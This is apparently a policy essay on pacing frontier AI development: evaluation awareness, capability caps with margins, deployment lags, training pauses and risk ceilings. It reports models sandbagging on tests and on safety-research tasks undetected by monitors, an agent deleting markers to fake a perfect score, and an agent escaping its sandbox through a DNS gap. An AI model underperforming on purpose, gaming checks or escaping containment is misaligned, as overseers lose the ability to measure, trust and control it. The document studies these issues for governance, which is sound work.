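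Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, such as deleting data without permission. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still committed about 57% fewer, so its expressed awareness does not explain its better behaviour. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

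An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work.

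All of this evidence is about whether a model cheats or exceeds its permissions. There is much less evidence on whether a model solves fewer problems when it recognises a test, which is what matters for a cap. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests. That is mildly reassuring, but a cap could weaken the difference. A high score on a capability test could then stop the model's release, so the test would have consequences for the model, much as a safety test does.

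*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed when their prompts led them to believe that high ability would get them shut down. According to the paper, models can do this without training in deception if they have cues about what the test is for. The effect was weaker on programming tasks, where models wrote that they would underperform but then produced correct code.

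Better models may also be better at deliberately scoring low on tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' MMLU scores, then told the models to hit specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. Neither result shows that a model will underperform without being told to.

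The best evidence about an unmodified model comes from an OpenAI report quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. In most of the sessions that first made researchers suspicious, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

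OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. Marcus Williams, who works on the problem at OpenAI, suggests that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told the model to be careful, which fits that explanation. Tests of dangerous abilities ask a model to break into systems or plan experiments with pathogens, which looks at least as dubious as safety research. A model could therefore score below its real ability on these tests without trying to deceive the evaluators.

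Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models identify a given benchmark as a test, so a regulator could use it to choose among benchmarks. OpenAI's replayed tasks were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under perfect realism. But making a test less recognisable won't help if the model holds back because of the test's subject.

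### Can anyone put an upper limit on the gap?

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that some prompt nobody has tried might always work better. Evaluators can raise their estimate of a model's ability by working harder, but they can never be certain they have found its maximum.

Developers can calculate the most that some sources of error could lower a score. For example, some models refuse dangerous questions they could answer. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts such refusals as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and refuses another 15%, answering the refused questions could raise its score to at most 55%. This calculation doesn't show whether the model could have answered the remaining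 45%, which it tried, or appeared to try, and got wrong. Developers can also test a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in tests of influence campaigns.

Fine-tuning access can reveal more hidden capability than either method, because it can also bring out abilities that prompts miss and performance that a model is withholding. But it requires a good demonstration for each kind of task. Although training on other tasks helped against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, it would not have exposed a model that underperformed only on certain tasks, as Oak did. A regulator would need demonstrations for each dangerous ability the cap covers, and a developer would have to let outsiders train its most valuable models.

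A regulator could also test each model again six months and a year after release, using the best methods then available. Three days is a short time to examine a new model, and the blue team that missed Oak ran out of time. Retesting would come too late to prevent harm from that model, especially if anyone could download it. But over several models, the difference between the first and later scores would show how much a first test usually misses. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests with the original tools and token budget, to separate what evaluators had missed from what new tools had added.

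### A threshold with a margin

Until such a record exists, a regulator would have to base its margin on the few gaps that researchers have measured:

| Model | Comparison | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (built to underperform on hacking) | One demonstration against none | 35 |
| Oak | With the password against without | 13 |
| Honest model, science questions | One demonstration against none | 10 |
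| GPT-6 Astra, coding | Capabilities description against safety description | 6 |

Suppose a law is meant to keep models from completing more than 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and evaluators may only prompt the model. To allow for a gap as large as Oak's, the regulator would subtract 35 points and forbid any model that scores above 25%. If it used the password gap instead, it would subtract 13 points and set the limit at 47%.

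Epoch AI's formula can convert the margin into time. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, moving from 25% to 60% takes about 7 index points, or six months of progress at 14 points a year. On one with WeirdML's slope, it takes about 19 points, or 16 months. A company whose model hides nothing would have to stop that much earlier because another company might cheat.

If the company lets evaluators fine-tune the model on one demonstration before they score it, a model like Oak that scores 25% when prompted would score 60%. The regulator could then reduce the margin to, say, 10 points, to cover whatever fine-tuning still misses, and set the limit for the fine-tuned score at 50%, which the model like Oak would fail. An honest company's model that gained 10 points from the training could have a prompted score of up to 40%, compared with 25% under the first rule. On the same two slopes, the difference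 is roughly three to seven months of extra development, which gives the company a reason to allow the fine-tuning. The 10-point margin is a guess, because nobody has measured what remains hidden after fine-tuning in a frontier model.

A margin in percentage points doesn't work when the ceiling is low. If the law allowed models to complete only 30% of the tasks, subtracting 35 points would forbid even a model that completed none. The regulator could use an odds ratio instead. The 35-point rise from 25% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 4.5. Dividing the odds at 30% by 4.5 gives a limit of about 9%, which a model would exceed by completing ten tasks out of 100.

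## What would restricting AI's part in building AI limit?

A regulator could let a company build a model but restrict its use in building the next one. Customers could use the new model for law, medicine or software, but the company's own researchers could not, or would have to wait. Such a rule targets the feedback loop that worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. The term covers several different activities, and a developer can allow some without the others.

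### Five permissions

A developer can allow or forbid a model to write research code, change its own tools and prompts, produce or grade training data, launch training runs, and change weights (a model's parameters). By the end of 2025, researchers had built small working examples of all five.

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, wrote research code. A person supplies a program and an automatic test of how well it works. Gemini models propose changes, and the system tests each new version and uses the best ones as the basis for more changes. One result sped up an operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Another improved how Google assigns jobs to machines, freeing 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a 1% saving equals a little over two days of growth.

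Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite the software around it while the underlying language model stayed fixed. At each step, an agent from the system's archive studied a record of its own failures and changed its own code, and the system kept the new version if it still worked. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. Its changes included better editing tools and a way to compare several candidate solutions. In a side experiment, the researchers asked for an agent that would stop inventing test results, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. A model allowed to change its own tools may therefore also be able to change the checks on it.

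SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, 2025), combines the other three permissions. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it, and an ordinary fine-tuning program trains the model on those statements. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write the kinds of statements that led to better answers when it could no longer see the passage. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. In another experiment, the model chose the settings for its own training runs on visual puzzles and succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose well. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them.

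SEAL changes its weights only indirectly, by writing data that a fine-tuning program then trains it on. A rule that merely barred models from editing their own weights directly would therefore restrict very little, since a model that picks the data and the fine-tuning settings largely determines what the weights become.

| Permission | How a developer could withhold it | An easy way round |
|---|---|---|
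| Write research code | Block the model's access to research code | Staff copy in code that the model wrote elsewhere |
| Change its own tools and prompts | Make those files read-only | A person applies the changes the model suggests |
| Produce or grade training data | Keep its outputs out of training sets | An outside firm supplies the data |
| Launch training runs | Require a person's login | A person approves every request unread |
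| Change weights | Let only an approved program alter them | The model chooses the data for that program |

This is the easiest kind of rule in the debate to check, because inspectors can use logs to see whether a model had each permission. But the permissions limit only what the model may do by itself, and most ways around them involve having a person approve or carry out the model's actions. The rule slows research and adds some oversight if that person actually reviews each step, but a company can comply and lose almost no speed if the person approves a hundred AI-written experiments a day.

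### How much of the research does AI already do?

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about AI's part in building AI. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of a company report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%. These figures count a routine test the same as the few lines that contain a new idea, and they don't measure who decided what to build.

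The amount of code has also grown, with Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is still worth as much as it was, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Kwa works at METR, but this is a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree. In Redwood Research's model, doubling labour with the same computing makes research about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). A rule that let AI write code but withheld the other four permissions would not limit that gain.

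According to the filing, daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. Anthropic's models did not improve nearly 45 times as fast. Either much of the extra code matters little, or writing code is no longer the main constraint on research.

According to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the company's overall AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic obtained these numbers by having its own models rate the work. A legal limit on this share would therefore depend on how the rating model applies the word "led", and a new version of that model could suddenly change the result. A company could also lower its figure by having a person write the first paragraph of every project plan. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from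 this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, which is a long extrapolation from about six months of data.

Asking the researchers doesn't settle the matter. METR found in early 2025 that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In a later survey of AI use, METR's staff, who knew that result, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other subgroup (METR, 2026). In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

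Staff may also be answering different questions. Ten times as many researchers would get less than ten times as much done, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another. Making every existing researcher think, read and type ten times as fast would increase output far more. Redwood Research asks Anthropic to say which of these it means, and suggests that someone outside the company run the surveys.

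### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, avoids some of these problems by examining first how fast the models improved and then why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

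The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speedup in the AECI, compared with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

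The fitted lines can also be disputed, because the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models that no outsider can test. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise rose at the old rate. The results from the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

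dprkay, who proposed a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, tried other versions too. A new model needs time to affect research, and starting the new slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model gives 1.69. Anthropic's smaller Opus models, taken alone, improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models at 27 to 29. Both lines can't continue for long, or the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up by learning from Mythos, and guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could still be noise.

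METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup is much more tentative, and it thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

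Tadepalli objected that a company whose researchers speed up will also give them more computing. If labour and computing grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect in the research formula, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

This share determines how much a complete ban on AI in research would slow growth at first. The AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, a ban would bring growth down to about 18 points a year. If it caused 44%, growth would fall only to about 23. Either way, growth would stay above the old rate. Most of the ban's benefit would come later, from preventing the further acceleration that better models would bring. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration over the next year.

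Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher's work. Better algorithms normally supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If they supply between half and two thirds, and training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Labour is only one input to finding better algorithms. If it matters about as much as computing for experiments, the speedup in labour must be roughly the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra widens the range for algorithms to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which gives a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times.

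Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two figures are strikingly close, but this isn't strong evidence because people have badly misjudged their own speed before. Cotra's reasoning also assumes that nothing else grew unusually fast. If experiments got more computing power, as Tadepalli thinks, the same progress would require much less help from AI.

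Anthropic already has a rule that depends on these estimates. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version.

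METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Three months of doubt may be tolerable for a voluntary policy. But a law that took effect at a doubling would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, when the margin of error was many times larger than that difference.

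### Lags and freezes

A deployment lag lets AI do as much research as the company likes but prohibits the newest models from doing it, so nobody has to measure AI's share of the work. Under an X-month lag, as elifland and romeo define it, researchers may use only models at least X months old, or newer ones that are no more capable than those. A freeze instead bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. This requires a capability score, with the problems that involves, while the basic form of a lag requires knowing only how old each model is.

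A lag can apply only within the company or to customers as well. An internal lag costs little revenue because the company can sell the new model immediately.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait when it delayed its next large training run.

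The effect of a lag on research speed depends on how quickly AI's contribution is growing. Suppose improvements in AI double the speed of research every year. A company whose research models are t years behind then works at 2^(−t) of the speed it would have with the newest ones. A 14-day lag (t = 0.038) reduces its speed to 97.4%, a loss of about 3%. The last column of the table assumes that AI doubles research speed every six months instead.

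| Lag | Speed lost, doubling every year | Speed lost, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% |
| 60 days | 11% | 20% |
| Three months | 16% | 29% |
| Nine months | 41% | 65% |

Models arrive in steps, which changes the result little. If a company finishes a new model every three months, each one raises research speed by 19%. During a 14-day wait to use a new model, the company works 16% slower than it could, which is a loss of about 2.4% over the thirteen weeks between models.

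These losses compound, because slower research also delays the next model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran Amodei's proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

The total delay can be longer than a single wait. Suppose each new model doubles research speed, but researchers must wait 60 days to use it. During that wait, they use the previous model to do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so each generation delays them by 30 days. Four generations on the way to superintelligence would add up to a delay of 120 days.

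Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". If each day of waiting adds a little over two days of delay, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of the 60-day wait added less delay than each day of the 14-day one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

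The wait also gives people time to test a model before it takes part in research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how this could work. A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. For each checkpoint it wants to use, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm which model the developer is running without holding a copy. Until the waiting period ends, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those in long projects or large groups of agents, take longer to show up.

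The effect of the 14-day wait depends on when it starts. On METR's chart, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair consists of different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, or about three weeks of recent progress. If the wait started at an early checkpoint and the company could use the final version when it ended, the extra training could be worth more than 14 days of progress. Giving every checkpoint its own hash and its own wait would prevent this.

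annawang would let the company go on training a checkpoint during the wait. Blocking the training too would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let better algorithms pile up unused. Small improvements need no wait under this plan. A model family comes under the rule when any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Because the comparison is with that model and not with the latest one in use, a company can't escape by making many small steps. But someone has to judge what is "substantially" more capable, so even this design doesn't do without capability measurements altogether.

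### Lags compared with caps on research compute

Under the square-root rule, a cap of 15% on research compute immediately slows progress to about 48% of its former speed. If AI doubles research speed every year, a lag would have to be nearly 13 months to slow progress as much. A lag that covers only models finished after the law passes has no effect on the first day, because the company keeps the models it already uses.

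A nine-month lag would slow research more than the cap, rather than less, if AI's contribution grew fast enough to double the speed of research in less than about eight and a half months. A cap at a constant share also loosens as the company adds chips, whereas a lag always keeps researchers nine months behind the newest model. But if the lag succeeds in slowing research, its effect shrinks, because a nine-month-old model is then not as far behind in capability.

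The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of lags, because they slow development most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when development is most dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research much can readily accept a lag, since they would expect it to slow very little. A cap, by contrast, takes away the same share of a company's research computing whether or not AI speeds up research.

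Lags also have benefits that don't depend on speed. They postpone when a model is both able to sabotage research and in a position to do it, for instance by training its successor to share its aims. With a lag, the public would also tend to get each model before the company's researchers do, whereas companies now often use their best models privately first. Outsiders would then have months to find a model's faults before it helped design anything.

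elifland and romeo, who lean slightly towards caps over lags and freezes, say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, to get the immediate slowdown of the cap and the longer-lasting effects of the lag. They think the choice is close enough that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible. I would put more weight on the growth rate than their verdict does. METR's results leave open whether AI's contribution doubles in six months or in two years, and that range is wide enough to reverse the ranking.

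They published the comparison quickly because Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just argued for blocking internal use of new models rather than moving computing power out of research. He mainly had in mind a system in which a risk assessment determines when the block applies. Assessors could let a model start research at once if they thought it safe, and might never allow one that worried them to start. This would delay harmless models less than a fixed lag would, and it sets no upper limit on the delay for dangerous ones. It also directly addresses the danger of a model corrupting its successor, which a compute cap only postpones.

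Blocking a model after it exists still leaves some dangers in place. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to any scheme that only stops dangerous deployments, because a thief could still steal the company's new algorithms even if the company never used or built a dangerous model. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Blocking internal use partly reduces the risk from theft, because researchers without the newest AI discover fewer algorithms worth stealing. But it does so only while the block is in force, and a scheme that depends on risk assessments might not impose one until late.

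### What an auditor would have to see

Lifland argues that checking a lag takes the same accounting as checking a share of computing, even though the auditor only has to confirm that certain models are not doing research. The auditor must make sure that no internal job runs a restricted model, which means knowing what every internal job runs. As with a compute cap, the company must also show which jobs really serve customers and that it has no hidden machines.

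The log that Larsen and Dean propose for compute disclosures would supply much of this. An auditor could search it for internal use of restricted models and trace any research jobs those models launched.

Gaps in the log weaken a lag more than they weaken a cap. A company that hides 1% of its computing from a cap can exceed the cap by about 1%. If it runs a restricted model on that 1%, the model can't replace thousands of research agents, but it can review the most important designs and suggest better ones. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100 chips at full speed could handle 1,000 tasks of 50 million tokens each in a week. A few good ideas from those tasks could be worth more than all the routine coding done on the company's recorded machines, and the log wouldn't show where the ideas came from.

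A company could also use its customers to get around a lag that applies only internally. Once the new model is on sale, an outside firm can use it for AI research and pass the results back. The company's researchers could also subscribe to a rival's newest model. Lifland would have auditors check for both. Extending the lag to customers would remove most of the temptation to evade it, but the company would lose months of sales and the public would lose its early look at the model.

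Someone must decide what counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge this from a model's activity, with some practice. Training runs and experiments clearly count. It is harder to classify a model that summarises papers for a researcher, fixes the company's general software, drafts a memo on next year's hiring or helps design chips. The Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also suggests that safety work could use the newest models only within a fixed share of computing, and that the company would have to publish the results of that work.

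Limits on AI's share of research would need all of this, plus a unit for measuring that share. The easiest candidate to count is a company's spending on AI per researcher. dprkay estimates from a chart OpenAI published that this figure doubled at OpenAI between 10 July and 15 August 2026, reaching $7,500 a day for the heaviest tenth of users. The estimate is probably based on the prices customers pay. An auditor could find such spending in the company's accounts. But as models improve, each dollar buys more research, so a company could hold its spending flat while AI took over a growing part of the work.

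## Could the limit be set on time or on risk instead?

A regulator could require a delay before each large training run or between generations of models. Anyone can check a date, and units of time stay fixed, while the amount of capability represented by a dollar of AI spending, a chip or a benchmark point changes from year to year. The regulator could also limit danger, either by capping estimated risk or by letting companies advance only when their safety work has reached a stated result.

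### A six-week delay to one training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym reprints in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model's weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

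A day later, Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. Both descriptions can be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over a rival and still hardly change when anyone reaches dangerous capabilities.

The delay slows progress so little because it postpones only the training run. Researchers keep running smaller experiments, improving the models they have and using those models in their work. The company can also use the chips reserved for the run for experiments until January. The run then starts with six more weeks of discoveries, and perhaps with more chips. The new model arrives six weeks late, but it is better than the one the company would have trained in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's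 help with research.

Suppose again that AI doubles research speed every year and that the company finishes a new model every 13 weeks. If a day of research with the old model is worth 100 units, a day with the new one is worth 119. Without a delay, the company does 91 days of research at 119 units a day before the following model arrives, for a total of 10,829. With the delay, it does 42 days with the old model at 100 units a day, then 49 days at 129 units a day with a model six weeks further along the trend. That total is 10,521, and the shortfall of 308 units equals 2.6 days of research at 119 units a day.

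| What the company does for six weeks | Research lost, in days |
|---|---|
| Postpones one run and trains a better model when it starts | 2.6 |
| Postpones one run and trains the model it had planned for November | 6.7 |
| Stops all research and training | 42 |

This is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, so the close match with its estimate is partly luck. But it shows that what the company stops matters more than how long it stops. Halting all research for one week would set the company back further than delaying one training run by six weeks.

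Repeating the delay would slow research by only about 4%. If a law required six extra weeks between runs, the company would finish a model every 19 weeks instead of every 13, and the model in use would be three weeks older on average. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company applied it throughout. That is several times the postponement from a single six-week delay, because the wait applies to every new model.

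Anthropic's stated reason for the delay still holds, since its security staff get six extra weeks before there is a new model to steal. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That would slow the research that continues during the delay. Lifland's estimate doesn't include this effect because it covers only the pause in pretraining.

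### What exactly has to stop?

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered more activities. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's announcement, describes what led to the pause. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to look up information escaped the network restrictions of its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached a public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes.

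Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest generation of models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT stayed available, and customers kept their access to OpenAI's models. The company said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more alignment measures, so it lost that run as well as the weeks of the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reported that the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

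An auditor couldn't enforce such a pause by checking dates alone, because outsiders don't know when a training run would otherwise have started. A company could present an ordinary slip in its schedule as the required pause. It could also begin the run early and call the first weeks an experiment.

Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes two kinds of pause, one that stops frontier training runs and one that also stops small-scale capabilities research. Irving would let a company that pauses alone define the pause to suit its own teams and refine the definition with others later, which makes a voluntary pause easier to start. But rivals deciding whether to follow would need to know which kind it was, since the first may set a company back a few days and the second may set it back by the whole length of the pause.

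The AI Futures Project includes the stricter kind of delay among its August proposals, as a stopgap. Companies would have to use all their computing to serve customers, which rules out frontier training and large experiments, though they could still generate training data in advance. An auditor would have to check what every job on the company's chips was for, as under a cap on research compute. A delay that stops progress therefore needs nearly the same inspections as the caps it was meant to replace, although a delay to one conspicuous training run is easy to verify.

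### A ceiling on estimated risk

Many people who want to slow AI down would welcome faster progress if they thought it was safe. The AI Futures Project therefore considers limits on capability or computing to be imperfect substitutes for a limit on risk. Its example is a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk from a company's work over a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

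The 1% figure comes from a hypothetical example. The Project supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to progress from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. It supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three leading companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%.

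That calculation assumes the period lasts only as long as it would at full speed, but the rule is supposed to slow companies down. If the same progress took 30 months and all three companies stayed at the ceiling throughout, the total risk would be 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. A monthly ceiling limits how fast risk builds up, so a regulator that wants to limit the total also needs a risk budget for the whole period.

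Even a 1% risk per month is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. The Project notes that the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread evenly over every hour of the month, is about 14,000 times that rate.

To apply the ceiling, an assessor would have to estimate how capable the next model will be, how likely it is to act against its developers' intentions, how likely the company's controls are to fail, and how likely managers are to ignore their own emergency plans. These estimates roughly multiply, so if one assessor's figures are twice another's on all four, their final risk estimates differ by a factor of about 16, for example 3.2% a month versus 0.2%.

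The assessors would also need to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, may come after governments have lost the power to intervene. The Project prefers early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, but acknowledges that these are harder to agree on and still vague.

Well-informed people already disagree this much. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. Even within the AI Futures Project, median forecasts of when coding will be fully automated range from 2027 to 2030.

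Gan runs a model of safety spending with a starting risk of either 75% or 25%, which can serve as the estimates of two assessors. Spread over the same 54 company-months, these are risks of about 2.5% and 0.5% per company-month. The first assessor would order companies to slow down sharply, while the second would let them continue at full speed. Eighteen months without a takeover would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because that outcome would have a 25% chance if the first assessor were right and a 75% chance if the second were.

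Averaging the assessors' answers would produce a decision, but the decision would depend on the kind of average. If one assessor estimates 0.1% and another 2.5%, the ordinary average is 1.3%, which is over the limit. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.5%, which is under it. The outside assessments that companies now allow offer little guidance, because the Project's example, METR's risk report, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

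Some safety decisions don't depend on the absolute level of risk. Gan found that a company can do safety research with computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and that it gains little by also cutting capabilities research. This holds for both starting figures. With the lower one, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. A regulator could rank policies this way without knowing which starting figure was right, but it would need to know to enforce a 1% ceiling.

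The case for a risk ceiling is that it rewards precautions that other caps don't. A company could get permission to advance by choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much computing. If the company caught a model trying to pass on its own aims to its successor, it would have a strong reason to withdraw the model. Under a compute cap, it could keep using the model at a slower pace.

The AI Futures Project nonetheless puts the ceiling last in its suggested order, because it would take the most preparation. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove, whereas a compute limit applies to every company equally. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and deployment. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current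 state of risk assessment, and that it is better for the government to make them than for companies to judge themselves.

### Letting safety work set the pace

A milestone rule bars a company from going beyond a set level of capability until it has achieved a stated safety result. This fits the purpose of pacing in Amodei's September essay, which is to give risk prevention time to keep up. It also requires someone to measure both whether a model has reached that level and whether the safety work is good enough.

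OpenAI has had a rule of this kind since 2023. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have such safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

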